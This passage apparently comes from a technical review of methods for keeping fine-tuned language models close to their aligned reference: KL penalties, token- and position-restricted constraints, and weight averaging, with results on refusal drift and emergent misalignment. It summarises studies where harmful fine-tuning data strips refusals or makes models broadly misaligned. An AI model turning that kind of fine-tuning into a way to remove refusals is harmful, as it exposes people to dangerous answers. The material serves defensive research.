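The term r(i) ln r(i) doesn't depend on the adapted model, so apart from a constant the loss is

−Σ [ d(i) + λ r(i) ] ln p(i).

The weights in brackets add up to 1 + λ. A loss of this form is lowest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, which gives

p(i) = ( d(i) + λ r(i) ) / (1 + λ).

This is an exact weighted average of the data and the reference, with w = λ/(1 + λ). Yu, Yao and colleagues (2013), in *KL-Divergence Regularized Deep Neural Network Adaptation For Improved Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, used the same idea to adapt a speech recogniser from small amounts of data. They showed that adding the KL term is equivalent to changing the target distribution in ordinary training.

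The one-parameter theory therefore applies to each probability. The best weight was w* = v/(v + Δ²), which corresponds to λ = v/Δ². If the correct probability of a token is 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.4, then Δ² = 0.01. With ten examples, v = 0.025 and the best λ is 2.5, but with a thousand examples the best λ falls to 0.025.

The direction KL(adapted ‖ reference) has no such formula. Suppose the data always continue with the same token, to which the reference gives probability r. The cheapest way for the model to divide the remaining probability is in the reference's own proportions, so the loss is

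−ln p + λ[ p ln(p/r) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−r)) ].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

1/p = λ[ ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(r/(1−r)) ].

The table solves this for λ = 0.1. It also gives the chance of producing ten such tokens in a row.

| Reference's probability | Best p, KL(reference ‖ adapted) | Ten in a row | Best p, KL(adapted ‖ reference) | Ten in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.910 | 39% | 0.996 | 96% |
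| 0.001 | 0.909 | 39% | 0.968 | 72% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.909 | 39% | 0.685 | 2% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.909 | 39% | 0.484 | 0.07% |

KL(adapted ‖ reference) is the more lenient penalty when the reference gives the new answer a probability of one in a hundred, but much the harsher one when the answer is nearly impossible under the reference. Most new facts, put in ordinary words, consist of tokens that are at least plausible, but an instruction to read "+" as multiplication produces tokens that a well-trained model gives almost no probability.

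These figures are idealised, because a real network can't set each probability separately and few answers contain ten surprising tokens in a row. A system that always picks the most probable token would also give the taught answer at p = 0.685. At p = 0.484 it might not, because if the reference is confident, nearly all of the remaining 0.516 would go to the reference's most probable token.

### Fifteen aspects of alignment

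Elcock and colleagues provide the broadest measurements of what the penalty preserves. They trained four aligned models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights on maths problems or programming tasks. They then compared each model with its original on fifteen aspects of alignment, including refusal, truthfulness, sycophancy, stereotyping and stated willingness to accept shutdown, for a total of 60 comparisons.

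SFT without a penalty moved the scores by an average of 4.96 percentage points, with individual changes from −26 to +18. RLVR moved them by 1.53 points. Under SFT, 28 changes were for the better and 30 for the worse. That count depends on which direction is considered better, and the paper's list of tests oddly marks a lower rate of accepting modification as better under corrigibility.

Elcock and colleagues repeated SFT on two of the models with a penalty on KL(adapted ‖ reference). They split the tests into 112 finer comparisons and classed each as equivalent to the baseline (within 5 points), shifted, or indeterminate.

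| λ | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate | Mean absolute drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 33 | 47 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 49 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 50 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 53 | 2.29 points |

The smallest penalty had little effect on the drift, and the largest halved it, to 2.29 points. Some of that remainder must be measurement noise. A test with 250 questions, such as the one for hallucination, has a standard error of about 3 points when the rate is near 50%, so the average drift could not have reached zero even if the two models behaved identically.

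As expected, the penalty undid improvements along with damage, because it measures only how far the model's outputs are from the reference's. Elcock and colleagues call λ a "tunable lever", but they report no task scores for the penalised models, and a model that had learned nothing would have drifted least. Their results therefore show how much drift each strength prevents, but not how much it reduces performance in maths or programming.

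The two models in the sweep may also be the easier cases. SFT moved their finer scores by 4.68 points on average, compared with 8.76 across all four models. Each setting was run only once, and Cao and colleagues found that runs differing only in their seed typically ended 5 points apart on harmful compliance. That gap is as large as the margin Elcock and colleagues used to class a score as equivalent, so the average trend is more reliable than any single comparison.

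Elcock and colleagues report that the RLVR runs drifted less relative to their baselines than any of the penalised SFT runs, although the RLVR runs used a KL coefficient of only 0.005. Coefficients in the two kinds of training are not directly comparable, but the penalty seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

Stopping training early looked like an inadequate substitute for penalising output changes. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on maths, the score for following formatting instructions had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint, out of an eventual drop of 11.8. Other aspects, such as sycophancy in one model, got worse early and then partly recovered, so stopping early could leave the model at its worst. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset of bad examples and found no strong run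 with better broad alignment at an equal or lower training loss. If that holds more widely, a developer who wants the same task performance with less drift has to change the objective or the data.

### Bad advice, swapped operators and Faroese

Kaczér and colleagues tested the penalty on a harder problem, emergent misalignment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers from one field (code, law, medicine or security) and then asked it general questions unrelated to that field. GPT-4o-mini scored its answers for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

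They also counted misaligned answers within the training field to measure whether the model could still learn what its data taught, even though no company wants a model that gives bad legal advice. In the legal case, training without protection produced misaligned answers to 25.3% of general questions. A penalty with λ = 0.1, measured on the training data, cut this to 2.2%. It also cut misaligned answers to legal questions from 22.7% to 8.7%.

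The right strength depended heavily on the data. With insecure code, λ = 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the model still learned to write insecure code almost as well (50.2% compared with 51.6%). With legal advice, the same λ left general misalignment at 18.4%. Raising λ to 0.3 reduced general misalignment to almost zero, but only 0.6% of legal answers were then misaligned, so the model had learned almost nothing from its data.

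To test the penalty on harmless tasks, Kaczér and colleagues made arithmetic problems in which the symbols change meaning. In one version, "+" means multiplication and "×" means addition. They also used questions about passages in Faroese, which has about 70,000 speakers and rarely appears in training data. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers, with λ = 0.1.

| Task | Before training | Ordinary SFT | SFT with KL penalty |
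|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 40.8% | 37.0% | 48.2% |
| "+" and "×" swapped | 0% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Harder redefinition 1 | 1.0% | 34.3% | 1.0% |
| Harder redefinition 2 | 0% | 37.7% | 0% |
| Faroese questions | 0% | 41.6% | 44.6% |

With redefined symbols, the penalised model ended exactly where it started. On Faroese it did slightly better than the model with no penalty.

These results come from single runs. Kaczér and colleagues write that KL and two other methods consistently raised the Faroese score when they repeated the experiment, but the repeated results they publish don't include KL. Five repeats of ordinary SFT had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a gain of 3 points is probably more than luck if KL runs vary about as little.

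### Does bias-variance theory explain the contrast?

The theory predicts the direction of every result in the table. In ordinary arithmetic, the reference is already a good guide, so Δ² is small. Plain fine-tuning made the model slightly worse, and penalising changes from the reference helped. With redefined symbols, Δ² is very large because the reference gives high probability to wrong answers, and v is very small because the training answers follow an exact rule. The best weight on the reference is therefore close to zero, and a fixed penalty mostly adds bias.

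Faroese is the puzzling case, because the untrained model scored zero there too. That score may be misleading, because the task is to copy an exact phrase from a passage, and a correct answer in a full sentence would count as wrong. If the reference already gave the right words a fair probability and only lacked the format, Δ² was small and some shrinkage should help. Kaczér and colleagues would probably disagree, since they chose the task because they thought it required substantial new knowledge. But the penalty did not obstruct the learning, which is easier to explain if the model had less to learn than its score of zero suggests.

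A developer therefore can't tell from a model's starting score whether an anchor will block a task. The probability that the reference assigns to the training answers should be a better guide, since the penalty acts on it. Calculating it takes one pass over the data. Kaczér and colleagues did not report this probability for either task.

It is harder to explain why the failure was so large than why it happened. The paper doesn't state which direction of KL it used. Under KL(reference ‖ adapted), a λ of 0.1 should leave each taught token with a probability of 0.91. Under KL(adapted ‖ reference), a taught token should still have a probability of 0.685 even if the reference gave it only 10⁻⁶. An answer with three such tokens would be right about a third as often as without the penalty, so accuracy would be about 10%, but the experiment found 0%. The legal data show a similar mismatch, because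 a λ of 0.3 should leave the data with 77% of the weight, yet it removed 97% of the in-field misalignment.

This could be because the reference's probabilities were far below 10⁻⁶, or because the code scaled the two terms of the loss differently, which would make the effective λ larger. The free-probability calculation also doesn't account for the short training run, which made only one pass over the data, or for the possibility that an unfamiliar rule has to become partly established before it generalises to new problems.

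The results also depend on how the experiment counts misalignment. A modest improvement in all the scores can move most of the bad answers across a fixed threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the usual measure changes substantially with the judge or threshold, even for the same outputs. When Kaczér and colleagues checked a subset of their results with a stronger judge, GPT-4o, the ranking of methods held, but the absolute figures could change.

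### Measuring the penalty on other prompts

A penalty measured on the task data opposes what the developer wants the model to learn, but this need not be true of a penalty measured on other prompts. In the formula p = (d + λr)/(1 + λ), a prompt that never occurs in the task data has no d term, so the best answer is the reference's own for any λ above zero. If the model could treat every prompt separately, even a tiny penalty on safety prompts would preserve refusals perfectly without hurting task performance. Any remaining conflict arises because the model uses the same weights for both sets of prompts.

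One method that Kaczér and colleagues tested mixes the reference model's answers to harmless general prompts into the training data. Averaged over answers that the reference generates, the ordinary training loss on these prompts equals KL(reference ‖ adapted) plus a constant, so the method amounts to a KL penalty on general prompts, estimated from one sampled answer per prompt.

They also proposed a way to choose safety data from an existing collection. They trained several misaligned models on other fields and scored each prompt and answer by

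(average loss under the misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model.

A high score marks an answer that is likely under the aligned model and unlikely under the misaligned ones. A small constant was added to the denominator to keep a few unusually predictable answers from dominating. Refusals were left out because they had made models incoherent on general questions.

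The table compares the methods for the 7-billion-weight model. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then to questions within the training field. The two data methods added 5% to the training set.

| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL on training data, λ = 0.1 | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
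| Reference's own answers to general prompts | 0.8 / 54.1 | 2.5 / 23.4 | 4.5 / 54.0 | 1.6 / 17.3 |
| Selected safety data | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

Both data methods protected general behaviour about as well as the KL penalty on the training data, without preventing the model from learning its field. The selected data also did not harm performance on the redefined arithmetic, where the model got 36.1% correct on the version that swaps "+" and "×". On Faroese, the model trained with the selected data scored 40.3%, slightly below ordinary SFT, so it gained none of the benefit that shrinkage gave there.

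The KL penalty did keep answers more coherent. Only 0.5% to 2.3% of answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 11% to 15% with the selected data and 11% to 23% with no protection. In a 32-billion-weight version of the model, the penalty also left less general misalignment than the selected data in three of the four fields. All these scores, too, come from single runs.

Kaczér and colleagues also penalised changes in the model's internal activations, measured at every fifth layer. The penalty had almost no effect on emergent misalignment at any strength from 0.01 to 1.0. It barely affected in-field learning either, so it may have been too weak even at 1.0, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether anchoring activations could work.

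### How much safety data the penalty needs

A developer who has safety prompts can train on written refusals or penalise the model's divergence from the reference on the same prompts. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *SafeGrad*. They trained Gemma-3-4B on 900 short texts to classify by sentiment and 100 harmful examples. They removed any part of the task gradient that conflicted with the safety gradient, then varied the safety loss.

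With ten safety examples, training on written refusals left 31.5% of answers to harmful requests unsafe, compared with 4.6% for a penalty on KL(reference ‖ adapted). More examples hardly improved the KL version, while the refusal version needed at least 100 to come close to the same result. Each prompt carries far more information about the behaviour to preserve under the KL penalty, because the reference's output gives a probability for every possible token at each position, while a written refusal only identifies one correct token.

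When a fifth of the data were harmful and there were 100 safety examples, the KL version reduced unsafe answers to 4.4%, compared with 11.7% for the written-refusal version, but used nearly twice as much memory-time. Yi and colleagues recommend the written-refusal version when computing power is limited.

In Yi and colleagues' experiments, the strength of the penalty mattered surprisingly little. Raising λ from 0.5 to 100 lowered unsafe answers from 4.4% to 3.4% and task accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. When Kaczér and colleagues measured KL on the training data, a threefold difference in λ determined whether the model learned. Measuring KL on separate prompts explains some of Yi and colleagues' tolerance to changes in λ, but removing conflicting gradients must also contribute. They did not vary λ without removing those gradients.

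In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues reached a similar ranking. They compared seven ways to prevent emergent misalignment and related failures with a limited amount of alignment data. A simple KL penalty on that data did better than more sophisticated methods, and just mixing the data into the training set was not enough. They still found a consistent trade-off between capability and alignment.

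That is less favourable to mixing than the results of Kaczér and colleagues, who reduced general misalignment in the legal case to 2.3% with a random 5% of extra data. Differences in models and data could explain the disagreement, and so could answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples at first seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of the effect came from differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Any test of how few safety examples are enough should therefore use answers about as long as those in the task data.

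### Prompts close to the task

Developers also have to choose the prompts on which to penalise changes. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used each original model's internal states to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the training data. After training on bad examples, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that data. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero in the original models.

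The format of the training data mattered as well as the subject. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. The test questions were ordinary conversation, so the result for advice rewritten as code fits the idea that the damage appears mostly on prompts that resemble the training data. That idea can't explain why insecure code rewritten as advice also did less harm.

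If benign data behave the same way, a penalty on unrelated general prompts applies where the least damage occurs. A company training on support tickets would do better if the penalty also covered requests that look like tickets but that the model should refuse, such as a request for another customer's address. The reference model still handles these requests correctly, and the risk of spillover from training is high. Li, Dai and colleagues did not test any penalty, so this is an inference from where the damage occurs.

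### The first few tokens

A developer without safety prompts can still restrict the penalty to the parts of an answer that matter most to safety. Qi and colleagues tried this in their 2024 paper, after finding that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. Their loss is not a plain KL term, though they derive it from a KL-regularised objective in reinforcement learning. It multiplies the ordinary gradient at position t by

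2σ( β_t [ log π_θ₀(y_t) − log π_θ(y_t) ] ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

At the start of training, the model and the reference assign each token the same probability, so the factor is 1 and the gradient is unchanged. The factor shrinks as the model raises a token's probability above the reference's. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.1. With β_t = 2, which Qi and colleagues used for the second to fifth tokens, only 2% of the gradient remains. With β_t = 0.1, which they used after the fifth token, 89% remains.

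They averaged three runs on Llama-2-7B-Chat. All figures are percentages, apart from a text-overlap score for the summaries and database queries.

| Training data | Harmful answers, ordinary SFT | Harmful answers, first tokens constrained | Task score, ordinary SFT | Task score, first tokens constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 4.6 | | |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.2 | 51.7 | 50.1 |
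| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Maths problems | 3.3 | 2.0 | 41.7 | 37.4 |

On tasks that had substantially weakened the model's refusals, the constraint only slightly reduced the improvement from training. On maths, where refusals were hardly at risk, it reduced the improvement by about a quarter.

### Tokens associated with refusal

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, restrict the KL penalty to certain tokens rather than certain positions. They compare an aligned model with its unaligned base version on harmful questions and pick the 50 tokens whose probability the aligned model raises most. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". The penalty gives more weight to the more important tokens.

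They tested it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained to sort news articles by topic, with harmful examples making up a tenth of the data. The table shows the results as components are added one at a time. Compliance is the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, that the model answered unsafely.

| Penalty | Task accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.9% | 95.0% |
| KL over the whole vocabulary | 89.3% | 73.0% |
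| KL over 50 safety tokens | 88.5% | 69.0% |
| Larger weights on important tokens | 89.2% | 51.5% |
| Reference predictions partly made without the prompt | 88.7% | 10.5% |
| Less of this change at later positions | 89.1% | 13.5% |

Restricting the penalty to the small set of tokens improved compliance by only four points, although the paper's title credits those tokens. By far the largest gain came from changing the reference's predictions. At each position in a harmful training answer, the reference predicts the next token from the request and the answer so far, and even an aligned model may continue an answer that someone else has begun. Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat completed a harmful answer harmfully 42% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57% of the time when given the first forty. A KL penalty on such data pulls the adapted model toward a reference that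 is itself complying with the harmful request. Wang and colleagues weaken this effect by mixing in the reference's predictions from the partial answer alone, without the user's request.

Wang and colleagues' penalty anchors the model to its reference but also pushes it toward the words most typical of refusals. It multiplies the reference's probabilities by importance weights, which are highest for those words, but leaves the adapted model's probabilities unweighted. As a result, the penalty is generally not zero when the two models are identical. If two tokens are equally probable under the reference and one has twice the weight, the penalty favours making that token twice as probable as the other. This might explain why Llama-3.1-8B complied with 9.5% of HarmBench requests before training on maths data with harmful examples, and with none afterwards. An ordinary anchor would not be expected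 to make a model safer than its reference. Wang and colleagues report no test of whether their models refuse harmless requests more often, which would be the obvious side effect.

The token penalty reduced accuracy even when the data contained no harmful examples. On harmless news articles, ordinary SFT left compliance at 8% and reached 90.9% accuracy. With the penalty, compliance was 6% and accuracy was 88.6%, a loss of 2.3 of the 7.7 points that training had gained.

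The first-token constraint from Qi and colleagues did badly in the same experiments. Qwen2.5-7B trained with it on maths data containing harmful examples scored 56.0% on maths, slightly below its score before training, while ordinary SFT reached 81.7%. The constrained model still complied with 80% of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the constraint didn't hurt the learning of maths, but the model complied with 78.5% of harmful requests. The constraint strengths that suited Llama-2 evidently did not suit these models, although tuning them for each model might have worked better.

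### Keeping a bad lesson narrow

All the methods above try to stop what a model learns about one subject from spreading to others. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why it spreads. A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, but it usually becomes misaligned on unrelated subjects too.

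They first had to show that a model could learn only the narrow lesson. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, an earlier research update by the same two lead researchers, describes how they trained on the bad medical advice with a KL penalty that preserved the model's behaviour in other domains. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. This worked with LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, and even with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activations.

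Even a very small change to the model can therefore keep a lesson within its domain, if the training objective requires it. Here the penalty confined the lesson without preventing the model from learning it, unlike the penalty that Kaczér and colleagues computed on the training data. The same approach should work when a company wants to teach a model something harmless, such as how to answer support tickets, without side effects.

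The narrow solution was fragile, however. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. According to Kaczér and colleagues' account of the work, general misalignment needs a smaller change in the weights, and a narrowly misaligned model becomes broadly misaligned after minimal further training without the penalty. A provider who uses such a penalty to contain side effects would therefore have to keep it in every later round of training.

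The finding about the size of the change also affects which anchor to choose. If the broad solution fits the task data with a smaller movement of the weights, L2-SP would favour the broadly misaligned model over the narrow one, because it penalises only the size of that movement. A KL penalty on other domains favours the narrow model, so two anchors that both keep the model close to its reference can still push it toward different behaviour.

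## Averaging the weights after training

A developer who has already fine-tuned a model without a penalty can still anchor it by averaging its weights with those of the reference, with no further training:

1. Fine-tune the reference θ₀ with no anchor to get θ̂, and keep a copy of θ₀.
2. Choose a share w for the reference and compute wθ₀ + (1−w)θ̂ for every weight.
3. Measure task loss and alignment loss on the result.
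4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other values of w, and keep the best compromise.

With LoRA, step 2 is a single multiplication. The weighted average of W₀ and W₀ + BA, with weight w on W₀, is W₀ + (1−w)BA, so w = 0.3 means scaling the adapter by 0.7.

### Why a partial average can keep most of both

Suppose task loss is lowest at θ̂, alignment loss is lowest at θ₀, and both rise quadratically along the straight line between the two models. The average then keeps a fraction 1 − w² of the task improvement and a fraction (1−w)² of the alignment damage.

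| Share of the reference, w | Task improvement kept | Alignment damage remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 91% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 51% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 1% |

The first steps from θ̂ back toward the reference raise the task loss very little, because it is flat at its minimum, but they reduce the alignment loss fastest, because it is steepest at θ̂. The averaged model may even beat θ̂ at the task on new data, because shrinking the weights toward the reference also lowers variance.

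Averaging depends on the loss staying low between the two models, and a model halfway between two good ones can be useless. Take a model with two weights, a and b, that outputs a·b·x. It outputs x when both weights are 1, and also when both are −1. The average of those two models has both weights at zero, so it outputs zero for every x. But if training moves the weights only from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1.3), the output goes from x to 1.56x, and the halfway model outputs 1.265x, very close to the midpoint of 1.28x.

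Large networks have many of these equivalent arrangements, so two networks trained from separate random starts usually can't be averaged. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* that the result is no better than a random classifier. A fine-tuned model, however, started at the reference, and earlier experiments had found that models fine-tuned from the same start tend to stay connected by a line of low error. A long run at a high learning rate could still take the model too far from the reference. Loss would then rise somewhere in the middle of the sweep over w, but the developer would see this reliably only by measuring both losses, because a low task loss all along the line doesn't guarantee that refusals hold up there too.

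### WiSE-FT

CLIP, an OpenAI model, matches images to captions, so it can name objects without training on a labelled dataset. Wortsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, made it better at ImageNet but worse at recognising the same objects in sketches, sculptures and unusual photographs. Their method, WiSE-FT, averages the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. The table gives the largest model's accuracy in percent.

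| w | ImageNet | Average of five other test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fine-tuned model) | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| 0.25 | 87.0 | 74.1 |
| 0.35 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.75 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| 1 (reference) | 76.6 | 73.3 |

The best share is about 0.35 for the task and 0.65 for the other test sets. The theory predicts a gap in this direction when the reference is more reliable away from the task data. Tuning on ImageNet alone would still have achieved 78% of the possible gain on the other test sets, far more than the task-tuned anchor saved in the two-direction example. As with L2-SP, this is probably because the old and new tests have much in common, unlike refusals and support tickets.

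Wortsman and colleagues recommend w = 0.5 when nothing else is known. Across two sizes of CLIP and two ways of fine-tuning, this came within 0.4 points of the best mix on an overall average of ImageNet and the other test sets, though the shortfall reached 2.4 points on one set. On a further test, of consistency across neighbouring video frames, the even mix scored 89.7%, about six points below both the best mix (96.0%) and the reference (95.8%).

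Averaging works partly because the more confident model has more influence on the result. This is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the two models' output scores before they become probabilities. In the first section's example, the reference refused a harmful request with probability 0.99 and the adapted model with probability 0.60. The log-odds are 4.6 and 0.4, which average to 2.5, or a refusal probability of 0.92, so compliance falls from 40% to 8%. A reference that only just refused would have much less influence. In CLIP, the reference tended to be the more confident model on the unusual images and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet, which is the pattern that makes averaging work.

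The method also helped where the reference was poor. On satellite images, accuracy was 28.0% before fine-tuning, 73.3% after fine-tuning and 73.0% with the even mix. On a shifted test set, the mix raised accuracy in the worst-served region from 46.0% to 49.5%. The one-parameter formula would have given a reference that far off only a small share. But accuracy depends only on which class scores highest, so halving a large change to the scores doesn't necessarily change the predicted class.

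Averaging worked less reliably on medical images. Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, trained models to spot tumours in tissue scans and tested them on scans from other hospitals. With about 3,000 or 15,000 training images, WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only combination that remained robust. In at least one of those settings, averaging failed to improve the robustness of MSN, a model that learns from unlabelled images.

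The two averages used different kinds of reference, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the theory that shrinkage should help most on small datasets. MSN cannot classify tumours until it is trained on labelled data, so Singh and colleagues had to use a reference whose last layer they had trained on the same few images. That reference was itself a noisy estimate, and its errors probably overlapped with those of the fully trained model. An aligned chat model is closer to CLIP's position because it already refuses dangerous requests before fine-tuning.

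### Averaging aligned chat models

Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, applied the method to refusals. They fine-tuned three aligned models with rank-8 LoRA on four benign tasks: step-by-step reasoning, answering patients' questions, writing code and calling software tools. They then averaged each fine-tuned model's weights with those of its reference, trying shares from 0.1 to 0.9, and kept the share that scored best on the task's validation data. Their reported results are means of three training runs.

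Each cell below gives the task score, followed by the percentage of 330 harmful requests that drew a harmful answer. Reasoning and code scores are percentages. The medical and tool scores measure similarity to a reference answer on a scale up to 1.

| Model and task | Reference | Fine-tuned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 / 1.2 | 67.8 / 12.4 | 69.2 / 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 0.524 / 1.2 | 0.571 / 38.9 | 0.574 / 4.1 |
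| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.6 / 1.2 | 74.2 / 11.7 | 75.3 / 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 / 9.1 | 65.9 / 17.9 | 67.0 / 12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tools | 0.936 / 9.1 | 0.937 / 8.1 | 0.949 / 9.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | 52.0 / 0.0 | 52.6 / 5.8 | 53.0 / 3.0 |

The averaged model did better at the task than the fine-tuned model in nine of the twelve combinations of model and task, and gave fewer harmful answers in ten of the twelve. In one of the two exceptions on safety, Qwen with tools, fine-tuning had made the model slightly safer than its reference, and averaging undid the improvement. In Llama, averaging also restored most of the ability to follow formatting instructions, which fine-tuning on reasoning and medical questions had damaged.

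These are good results for a method that uses no safety data, but choosing w by the task score leaves safety partly to chance. For example, Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP in the same experiments, which moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. On Llama's medical task, the SLERP model gave harmful answers to 24.3% of requests, compared with 4.1% for the straight average.

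SLERP's arc is unlikely to explain the difference in harmful compliance. The merging software treats SLERP as a straight average when two sets of weights point in nearly the same direction. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in similar merges, and a light LoRA run should leave the weights at least as close in direction. A more plausible explanation is the smaller reference share chosen for SLERP during validation. The two task scores were 0.579 and 0.574, a difference hardly anyone would notice in the answers, but harmful compliance differed sixfold. A developer who tested even a small set of harmful requests could have seen this and chosen the larger share.

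The tests used only direct requests, with no jailbreaks, and an automatic classifier judged the answers. None of the training data were harmful, so the results support averaging as a repair for accidental damage but do not show how well it would work against a customer who is trying to remove refusals.

### Different shares for different layers

A single w applies equally to every layer, although a language model's layers have different functions. The idea of varying w by layer comes from research on the reverse problem, in which models lose skills while learning values. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) started with OpenLLaMA-3B, already trained to follow instructions, and trained it further for helpfulness and harmlessness using a reward model based on human preferences. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily worse,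 a loss known as the *alignment tax*.

Averaging the weights of the models from before and after training restored much of the lost skill. It also gave a better trade-off between skills and values than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and a penalty on parameter distance (the reverse of the ranking in the earlier quadratic example). Here the earlier model has the skills and the later one has the values, so giving the earlier model a larger share of the average preserves more of the skills but less of the values.

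Lin and colleagues then averaged only a third of the layers at a time. Averaging the third nearest the input improved both the reward and the skills, while the other two thirds forced a trade-off. They explain this with a simplified model in which each network relies on n features, each feature fails with probability p, and the two networks have m features in common. The advantage of averaging for similar tasks over unrelated ones is

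F( √2(1−p)n / √(n+m) ) − F( (1−p)√n ),

where F is a cumulative probability, so it rises with its argument. If the networks use exactly the same features (m = n), the two terms are equal and the advantage is zero. If they share none, the first argument is √2 times the second, because different features seldom fail together. Layers near the input deal with things like word meaning, which both tasks need, so averaging there pools two sets of useful features. In layers that serve only one of the tasks, the other model has nothing to contribute and averaging merely dilutes.

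Heterogeneous Model Averaging fixes the mean share and searches for the split across three groups of layers that gives the highest reward. It did better than a uniform share with the same mean. On Zephyr-7B-β, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3% and the reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Six or nine groups did slightly worse than three, which the paper attributes to overfitting. In James–Stein theory, fitting many shrinkage weights to little data carries the same risk.

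Their recommended mix of 0.2 is hard to interpret. By their own formula, it gives the earlier model 80% of the weight, yet they say it does not harm alignment performance. That would be easier to believe if 0.2 were the earlier model's share, so a developer should check the code before copying the number.

### SafeMERGE

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, choose layers by how fine-tuning changed them. For each layer, they subtract the weights of the unaligned base model from those of the aligned one. The difference D records what alignment training did to that layer. If ΔW is the change that fine-tuning made, they compute

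ρ = cos( ΔW, CΔW ), where C = DDᵀ / ‖D‖,

which is high when ΔW lies mostly in the directions that alignment training used. If ρ falls below a threshold τ, they merge the layer. Otherwise they leave it alone. The best thresholds were between about 0.6 and 0.8 in all four models they tested.

This method averages the task adapter with a second LoRA adapter, trained on up to 2,500 public safety examples, instead of with the reference, so it can make a model safer than it was at the start. The table compares it with the plain average with the reference used by Farn and colleagues. Each cell gives task accuracy, then the percentage of unsafe answers to a standard set of harmful requests.

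| Model and task | Reference | Fine-tuned | Plain average | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, maths | 22.7 / 5.0 | 27.4 / 27.8 | 25.9 / 9.5 | 27.0 / 7.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, medical | 55.2 / 5.0 | 72.6 / 12.5 | 64.5 / 8.1 | 72.2 / 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8 / 11.3 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.1 / 13.5 | 78.5 / 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 54.6 / 14.2 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 78.4 / 10.1 |

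The plain average lost about half of what Qwen had learned about maths, whereas Farn and colleagues usually found a small gain. They picked the share with the best task score and would be unlikely to choose a mix that lowered the score by eleven points, so the comparison probably used a stronger anchor than they would have. It also gives SafeMERGE safety data that the plain average doesn't have, so we can't tell from the table how much of SafeMERGE's advantage comes from choosing layers.

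The choice of layers matters, though. When Djuhera and colleagues chose them by plain distance instead of by ρ, Llama-3.1's maths score fell to 42.1%, far below the 73.8% it had before any fine-tuning. A score so far below the reference model's suggests that the mixture of the two adapters left the region where averaging works.

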